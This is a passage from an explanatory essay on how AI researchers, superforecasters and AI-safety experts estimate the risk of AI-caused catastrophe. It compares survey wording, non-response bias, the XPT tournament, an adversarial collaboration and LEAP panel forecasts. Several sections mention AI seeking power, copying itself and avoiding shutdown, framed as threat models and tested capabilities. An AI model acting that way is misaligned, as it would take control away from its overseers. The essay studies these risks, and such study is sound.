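AI Impacts also asks everyone to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. They run from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first round, gives these medians for 2016:

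- 20% for extremely good
- 25% for on balance good
- 20% for more or less neutral
- 10% for on balance bad
- 5% for extremely bad

They add up to 80% rather than 100% because each median can come from a different person.

By 2022 the median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome had halved to 10%, and it stayed there in 2023. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three rounds.

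The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 68% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

In the 2023 survey, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9%, but the average answer to the general extinction question was 16.2%. The gap is odd because the 9% already assumes that somebody builds HLMI, which should make catastrophe more likely. Some respondents may have counted permanent disempowerment as merely "on balance bad", or thought that AI weaker than HLMI could cause it. The format probably matters too. Someone who has to divide 100 points among five outcomes may have few left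 for the last, a limit that doesn't apply to a single question about extinction.

### 2042 or 2098?

The effect of wording is clearest in forecasts of when machines will be able to do everything people can. AI Impacts asks some respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It asks others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

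| Round | 50% chance for every task by | 50% chance for every occupation by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI progress between 2016 and 2024 moved the forecast HLMI date by 19 years. Asking about jobs instead of tasks made almost three times as much difference in 2024.

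Grace and colleagues don't know why researchers expect full automation later when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. People are told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the task version. People who get the occupation version must first say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Picturing a surgeon's working day could plausibly make full automation seem further off than reading the phrase "every task" does.

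Another variation, which has a smaller effect, is whether respondents are given dates and asked for probabilities or given probabilities and asked for dates. In 2023, the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 34 years away for the first group and 17 years away for the second. The published date combines both groups' answers.

A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the task and occupation answers and recommends a range instead of a single year. It gives a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range represents the researchers' answers much more fairly than 2042 does.

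The three extinction questions gave fairly similar results, which AI Impacts takes as a sign that the answers are robust. But all three use the same format and nearly the same phrase, so the similar results only show that the answers are robust to small changes in wording. The 9% average from the question with five outcomes suggests that a bigger change would matter more.

### Do worried researchers answer more often?

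In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its survey didn't take part. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who aren't worried about AI were less likely to open the survey and would have given lower estimates of the risk.

Grace's main defence is that most people couldn't tell the survey covered risk, because the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Extinction first came up on the third page, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest. AI Impacts also compared the people who replied with those who didn't. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to reply and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation made the results look slightly too optimistic. Women replied at about two-thirds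 of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited.

She also looked separately at respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI, so this is good evidence that an excess of worried respondents didn't create the result. It is weaker evidence about the people who stayed away because they find the subject silly. Some researchers do refuse on principle. Dietterich, for example, declined partly because he rejected the survey's assumptions.

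Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which about 10% of non-respondents seemed to have skipped the survey because of their opinions, though she doubts the true share is that high. If it were, these people would make up about 8.5% of everyone contacted in 2023. If they would all have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share giving such an outcome at least a 5% chance would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would still be 5%.

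The newer median of 10% is more sensitive to this bias. Under the same assumptions, it would drop below 10%, because the share giving at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment in 2024 would fall from 51% to 46%. A larger bias would weaken both results further. If people who answer 10% or more were twice as likely to take part as everyone else, the 47% who gave such answers to the general question in 2023 would correspond to only about 31% of the researchers contacted. Grace's evidence doesn't suggest a bias that large, but it can't be ruled out when only 10–15% responded.

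### Did they mean 5%?

People who rarely estimate tiny probabilities might write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". Grace and colleagues acknowledge an experiment in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI in different ways. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'.

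Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a person who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as mistaken entries for a tiny risk. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who hadn't. If reflection exposed the answers as mistakes, their numbers should have been lower.

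These are good replies to the claim that respondents really meant one in a million, but they don't show that anyone thought hard about the difference between 2% and 8%. Respondents spent about a quarter of an hour on the whole survey, and some may have used 5% to mean "I doubt it, but I can't rule it out". In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Someone could believe that and still see a 5% chance of catastrophe, but most of the group don't seem seriously frightened.

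Grace argues that the survey results disprove the common belief that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The surveys support this point even if the probabilities are badly calibrated. She doesn't claim that the numbers are reliable forecasts, but she argues that policy has to rely on somebody's guesses in any case.

### Missing people and old answers

The companies that build the most advanced AI publish less than they used to at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents, so their researchers are probably under-represented. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts team acknowledges this in its report on the 2024 round. In 2023, the median risk estimates in industry and in academia were both at least 5%, which eases the concern somewhat, but "industry" includes many firms that don't work at the frontier. The missing researchers might give higher estimates, because they have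 seen more of the newest systems and, by Samuel Marks's account, senior staff at Anthropic worry more than junior staff. They might also give lower ones, because they chose to work on the technology and may profit from it.

The latest answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and opinions can change a lot in that time. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, while the mean answer about extinction hardly changed, going from 15.7% to 16.2%. The timelines from December 2024 are therefore more likely to be out of date than the risk estimates. One advantage of the older data is that the warnings of September 2026 can't have influenced it.

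### Other groups, other answers

Some groups give much higher numbers. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The audience at a Harvard event averaged about 50% when asked beforehand. Neither group represents AI researchers in general. People go into AI safety largely because they think the danger is serious, so we would expect a high average among its leaders whether or not they are right. These leaders have also spent years on the arguments, unlike most NeurIPS authors. Selection also affects who builds AI, since someone convinced that it would kill everyone might well choose not to build it.

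Existential risk seems a much smaller concern when researchers are asked an open question. Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. The team's own article, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title with "Our survey suggests not". This conclusion goes too far, because a person can worry most about disinformation, which is already happening, and also see a 10% chance of catastrophe later. The AI Impacts surveys show this mixture. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought the easier spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. The London survey also had a response rate of 4%, so non-response is an even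 greater problem for it than for AI Impacts.

Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. This is probably a poll by the news site Cybernews rather than another AI Impacts round. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October. The Cybernews poll also covered self-improving AI, and nearly 40% of respondents favoured a slowdown, not counting anyone who wanted a complete stop.

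In the Cybernews poll, 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run and 9.7% expected an extremely negative one. When asked how plausible it was that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, about 30% said "very plausible" and 33% "somewhat plausible". These verbal answers can't be converted into probabilities. The poll had only 103 respondents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten points either way.

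In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% preferred slower progress, 34% preferred faster progress and 29% preferred the current speed. Researchers may have become more cautious since then, but the survey and the poll are hard to compare because their samples and questions differ. AI Impacts asked what speed of progress would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, while the poll was about whether developers of the most advanced systems should slow down.

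### Two camps

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asking how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and how they reacted to common arguments and objections. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. Still, 78% of all respondents thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

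Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the argument that almost any goal gives a system reasons to seek power. Carlsmith's third step relies on this argument. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts, and Field suggests that advocates of AI safety should start by explaining these concepts.

That would work if learning the arguments makes people worry. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so they would know its vocabulary even if the arguments had never changed anyone's mind. Friends and colleagues could also influence both what people read and what they believe. Surveying each person once can't separate these explanations. A better test would be to explain instrumental convergence to a randomly chosen half of a group, then ask everyone for a probability.

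The AI Impacts results suggest that familiarity with the topic explains only part of the disagreement. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as the whole group, and those who had thought about them a lot gave only somewhat higher estimates. LeCun and Hinton have both known the arguments for years, and their estimates still differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

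## Why do trained forecasters and AI-risk experts give such different numbers?

People who answer the AI Impacts survey spend about a quarter of an hour on it and never have to defend their answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better forecasts, paid superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity to spend four months forecasting those threats, explaining their reasoning and arguing with each other. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. At the end, the median AI expert still thought an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times as likely as the median superforecaster did.

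### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, though some summaries swap the two figures. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the others worked on subjects such as nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general.

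The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. They compared notes in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts.
3. They argued in mixed teams.
4. They read the written arguments of another team and could revise their forecasts again.

Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts on questions that would be settled early, and win prizes for good explanations. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, defined a good explanation as one that moved other people's views in the right direction. The organisers could not pay participants for being right about 2050 or 2100, so they needed another incentive for those questions.

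### Rewards for predicting other people

The researchers used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends for questions where the truth comes too late to be useful. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. They scored higher the closer these predictions were to the forecasts those groups actually gave.

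Suppose a participant thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100. She predicts a median of 0.5% for the superforecasters and 4% for the AI experts. The real medians were 0.38% and 3%, so she would score well, and the organisers could pay her in 2022. The method relies on the other participants trying to find the right answer, because then working out that answer is a good way to predict theirs.

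But if they all make the same mistake, the method rewards her for predicting it. She can still enter 5% as her own forecast, but her score doesn't depend on how good that forecast is.

People who scored well on these predictions tended to give lower risks. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reports that the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

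This would favour the lower forecasts if people who are good at predicting each other's forecasts are also good at predicting the distant future. Hadshar cites some evidence of a link for short-term questions, but there is none for forecasts about 2100. Familiarity and similar views could also explain the result. Superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have discussed forecasting together for years. An expert who thinks like a superforecaster would also predict them well and give a low risk estimate.

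### A gap that narrows with time

XPT used the usual 10% threshold for a global catastrophe and counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. These were the median forecasts for AI:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Global catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
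| Global catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

PauseAI's figures of 3% and 12% appear to be the AI experts' medians for 2100, although the 3% was for extinction, not existential catastrophe in general.

In relative terms, the two groups disagree much more about the next few years than about the whole century. This would make sense if superforecasters expected roughly the same dangers to arrive later, though it doesn't prove that they do.

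Superforecasters were less worried than the experts about other threats too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that superforecasters gave a median 9% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, compared with the experts' 20%. For extinction, the medians were 1% and 6%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI.

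Superforecasters gave low probabilities but didn't dismiss the problem. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate between trained forecasters and experts did not materially change either group's views, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments.

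Participants who commented on the Institute's announcement blamed the format for some of the disagreement. One said he had a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous, and waited more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wanted video calls because he couldn't remember ever changing his mind about something this complicated after reading a comment thread. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the people best able to make many of the arguments for higher risk may have left.

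### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had all given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the XPT. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

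Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the opposing group, and the two had to summarise each other's positions.

Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse with no recovery. A collapse counted only if the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The definition therefore left out a future in which billions of people live on under the permanent control of AI. These were the forecasts for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100:

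| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The most worried sceptic ended at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%, but the concerned group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics' median.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that after GPT-4 was released, governments and the public took the risk more seriously than they had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. These changes narrowed the gap, but they are poor evidence that debate was the cause.

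The strict definition explains some of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's median to 32%. The medians still differed by a factor of 32, down from 170, so the two groups disagree about more than whether a few people in remote places would survive.

### What would change their minds?

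The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions about events by 2030 whose answers would change what people believed about 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, made quick forecasts on 33 and studied four in depth.

To see how much a question matters to someone, we need the chance that the event happens and the person's p(doom) in each case. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant with a p(doom) of 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event, which would bring her down to 6.2%. For her views to be consistent, she must go up to 29.7% if it doesn't happen, because

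0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

In their example, a sceptic starts with a 1% estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He sees a 20% chance of an alarming event that would raise his estimate to 3.37%. If the event didn't happen, his estimate would fall to 0.41%. For at least half of each group, the best question was about as informative as these examples or better. They estimate that such a question is 5–10% as informative as having an oracle reveal whether the catastrophe happens.

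One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement between the groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if testers found this by 2030, and concerned participants would become less worried if they didn't, because AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities.

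By the paper's estimate, the answer would on average shrink the gap between the typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%. Some possible findings would move people much further, but they count for less in this estimate because they are unlikely.

The sceptics' low starting point limits how much we can expect the answer to any question to change their forecasts. By the rule that Carlsmith applied to his own forecasts, someone whose forecast is 0.1% should see at most a 10% chance of it ever reaching 1%. Several surprises together might still matter much more than one, but the organisers didn't ask about combinations.

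The groups also wanted different evidence. Concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. Sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power harmfully. Both groups gave little weight to AI's near-term effect on the economy and to many measures of what AI can do. One of the more informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This may be conformity, but the researchers think it more likely that participants would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence.

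### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed much more about the very long run. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. Concerned participants gave a median 40% chance of at least one of these happening, and sceptics gave 30%.

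Concerned participants put most of that risk before 2100, while sceptics spread theirs more evenly. At a constant yearly rate, a 30% risk over a thousand years comes to just under 3% by 2100. The groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, with a median date of 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics.

The two groups may disagree about more than timing, because the question covered more outcomes as well as a longer period, and low well-being is far milder than extinction. Forecasters also have so little evidence about the year 3000 that two people may both say 30–40% simply because neither has any idea. I think the result shows that the sceptics have no general faith that AI will turn out well. Several of them said that even a 1% risk was far too high.

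### Two kinds of precedent

The most obvious difference between the groups is which precedents they use to set a base rate, meaning how often something similar has happened before. Sceptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and humanity has survived everything so far. They add that killing everyone is hard and that many things would have to go wrong in under 80 years.

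Concerned participants also cite a base rate, pointing out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. Many large mammals, for example, died out as humans spread across the continents. One concerned participant lowered his forecast during the project after looking more closely at how many species had gone extinct since humans arose. The dispute is therefore partly about which precedent fits AI.

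Concerned participants also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, such as the one for instrumental convergence, while sceptics wanted evidence that it happens. Each side thought the outcome the other expected would require many events to go a particular way. Carlsmith and Soares similarly broke opposite outcomes into steps.

One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project thought that the concerned side needs long arguments because it predicts a break with history, so it can't draw its reasons from history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with a good record of prediction, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough.

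Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that closed within two years. They haven't shown the same skill on questions like this one, which makes the reply less persuasive. Assuming that little will change works well for short-term questions, but it could work badly for a technology that changes the world once.

XPT gives some support to the idea that general outlook matters. People who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear war and disease, which have nothing to do with arguments about machine intelligence. But nobody has tested whether participants concerned about AI also trust long arguments on other subjects, or only on AI, the subject they work on.

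### Different expectations of AI progress

In 2022 the superforecasters expected AI to develop slowly. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* puts their forecasts of computing costs and spending into a model by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The model estimates when developers could afford to train AI that transforms the economy, and with the superforecasters' figures it gives a date of around 2090. Cotra's own estimate was 2050 when she published the model in 2020, and she moved it to 2040 in 2022.

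We can check how much this matters by asking people to assume the same progress. After XPT, the organisers asked some participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. These are Hadshar's medians for the people who answered:

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
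| From AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Assuming AGI by 2070 and moving the deadline to 2200 removes most of the relative gap. In percentage points, however, the gap grows from about 1.8 to 4. Expectations of progress explain part of the disagreement, and how large a part depends on whether we compare the forecasts by division or subtraction. (The questions with an assumption also left out the words "from AI", which muddies the comparison a little.)

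The 2023 project shows the limits of this explanation. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They differed on what would happen next. Sceptics thought that physical abilities would matter too, that a long tail of tasks would still need humans, and that society would have time to respond. But two people who both expect powerful AI by 2100 may be thinking of 2040 and 2095, which would leave very different amounts of time for a disaster.

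Since then, superforecasters' timelines have become as short as the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Institute's repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Experts and superforecasters now both give an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Superforecasters also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do.

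In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public about three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. According to the investment blog post *How fast is AI going to develop?*, superforecasters leaned towards slower progress than AI experts did.

### Who becomes an AI-risk expert?

Worried people are more likely to go into AI safety, which would raise the experts' numbers even if the arguments were weak. XPT's experts show signs of this selection. About 42% of them, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long treated AI as a major threat. The organisers of the 2023 project chose people for their opposing views, so we can't infer from its 20% and 0.12% what experts or superforecasters in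 general believe.

A commenter on the Institute's announcement of XPT suspected a subtler form of selection. Superforecasters routinely enter forecasting tournaments, but an academic who agrees to spend months debating existential risk with strangers is probably unusually open to strange ideas. In 2023 the Institute also noticed a possible difference between the groups, as the sceptics spent longer on each question and were better at meeting deadlines. It didn't test anyone's personality, so a difference in temperament remains a guess.

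But selection into AI safety can't be the whole explanation. The AI Impacts survey of the same summer went to machine-learning researchers in general, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%. That figure covers more outcomes than the XPT experts' 3% for extinction, but it gives little reason to think the XPT experts were unusually worried.

LEAP's results, however, are what we would expect if XPT's experts were more worried than most. LEAP has a broader panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists. Their median probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 is 10%, even if progress is rapid. XPT's experts gave 12% for an outcome with the same threshold, without assuming rapid progress. They answered four years earlier, so LEAP's experts gave the lower number despite having seen four more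 years of impressive AI.

Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title by doing well on questions where dramatic change is rare, and they may have kept the habits that worked on those questions.

### Do superforecasters know enough about AI?

After XPT, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. The 2023 project was partly a test of this idea. Sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky arguing for taking advanced AI seriously, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

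At the end of the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Sceptics named fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, competition between developers and the tendency of AI systems to seek resources, much as the concerned participants did. They missed one argument at the top of the concerned participants' list, that survival would also need many things to go right. Concerned participants could summarise the sceptics' case about equally well. Although the sceptics understood most of the opposing case, their median forecast had moved by 0.02 percentage points.

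A forecaster can know the arguments about AI risk without knowing the technology. One sceptic admitted to operating "completely outside of my area of expertise" when forecasting the price of computing power. Todd (2026) finds in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters underestimated progress over the previous 18 months more than AI experts did. In XPT, the superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

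Poor technical knowledge probably led the superforecasters to underestimate the speed of AI progress. It is less likely to explain most of the gap between the two groups' risk estimates, since the sceptics in 2023 already thought powerful AI was very likely this century. Two of those sceptics were experts, and several of the concerned participants had strong forecasting records.

Other good forecasters have given higher risks than the average superforecaster's 0.38%, so skill at forecasting doesn't always lead to an estimate that low. One commenter on the XPT announcement cites the users of Metaculus and Samotsvety, a forecasting group that did very well in Alexander's contests. The commenter, whose own estimates are also higher, concedes that confirmation bias may have made these examples stand out.

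Some of the disagreement may also come from how people use small numbers. In the lightning experiment, part of the same project as XPT, asking the question differently cut college graduates' estimates nearly a million-fold. An Institute staff member expects a smaller effect on tournament participants, because superforecasters have more practice with probabilities and experts had already formed their views. When he wrote that, nobody had run the experiment on either group.

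### LEAP's forecasts of harm

The Institute asked LEAP's panel about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It described two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these expert medians for a global catastrophe caused by AI:

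| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. Some thought smaller disasters would push governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

A newspaper could quote either 2% (the slow scenario) or 10% (the rapid one) as the experts' view, so an overall figure would help. In the first results, presented in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts gave the slow scenario a 28% weight and the rapid one 23%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. If the risk in the moderate scenario is between 2% and 10%, the weighted average is between about 4% and 8%.

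This is only a rough guide, because the weights come from an earlier survey and the Institute had to correct how it reported them. It had asked people to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the closest match to reality, so they were again predicting other people's answers. Someone who is sure that progress will be slow could still expect a third of the panel to disagree.

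The panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035 for experts and 35% for superforecasters. They thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

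Here the superforecasters are the more worried group, which I think is the most useful clue to the disagreement. They readily believe that AI will do serious damage, but many doubt that the damage will grow from 50 deaths to 800 million. The Institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for a global catastrophe, so it is unclear whether LEAP's superforecasters are still as doubtful of that growth as XPT's were.

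In the same survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Assuming rapid AI progress, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040.

### LEAP's forecasts of benefits

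A few days later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about the possible benefits of AI, in a survey that ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results. The table shows some of the expert medians beside those from the survey on risks.

| | Recent figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
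| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years (2023) | 85 years | 95 years |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $21 billion (2025) | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 | – | 2% | 10% |

Experts therefore expect rapid progress to bring both an extra decade of life and five times the risk of mass death. These forecasts are compatible because the 95 years is a median, and someone can assign a 10% chance to catastrophe without changing their median forecast.

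Experts doubted that the gains would spread evenly. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected rich economies to grow 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. They expected developing economies to grow close to 6%, about the same as in the 2000s. Some feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, depriving poorer countries of the usual way to escape poverty. Many thought people would still die of diseases that AI had helped to treat, because of poverty and weak health systems.

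The panel expected people's feelings about their lives to change very little. When the polling company Gallup asks people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, the average is 5.44, and it has barely moved in over a decade. The panel's median forecasts for 2040 were mostly about 5.5 to 5.6, however fast AI progresses. Respondents pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the Covid pandemic had shifted the score much, and some worried that AI would leave people without a sense of purpose.

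## How can two people bet on the end of the world?

Suppose a pessimist bets an optimist $100 at even odds that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. If she is wrong, she pays him $100, but if she is right, neither of them will be alive to settle the bet. Since she can only lose money and he can only win it, she should refuse the bet at any odds, even if she feels sure of doom. Her refusal and his eagerness to bet are therefore little evidence of what either of them believes.

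The optimist can pay first, or the two can bet on an earlier event that would leave them both alive to settle up.

### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made a prepaid bet with Yudkowsky by sending him $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. Because Caplan paid in advance, Yudkowsky can spend the money before the world ends if he turns out to be right.

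Most of the terms define what counts as the end of the world. The world has not ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Yudkowsky would owe the money even if AI had killed 99% of humanity or ruled permanently over the survivors. Under the terms, Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses an obedient AI to end the world. If everything looks normal at the deadline, neither man can argue that humanity is living in a simulation or that a hidden AI is deceiving everyone. If Yudkowsky dies first, the debt passes to his main heir, if that heir inherits more than $200 from him.

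Caplan made a second such bet in April 2026, with Greg Colbourn (spelled "Colburn" by Caplan), an investor who supports PauseAI. He paid Colbourn $250 and expects $500 back, adjusted for inflation, on the same date and terms as in the first bet. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) writes that only Yudkowsky had previously tried to make this bet with him, but Colbourn said in 2024 that he had tried to interest Caplan and failed.

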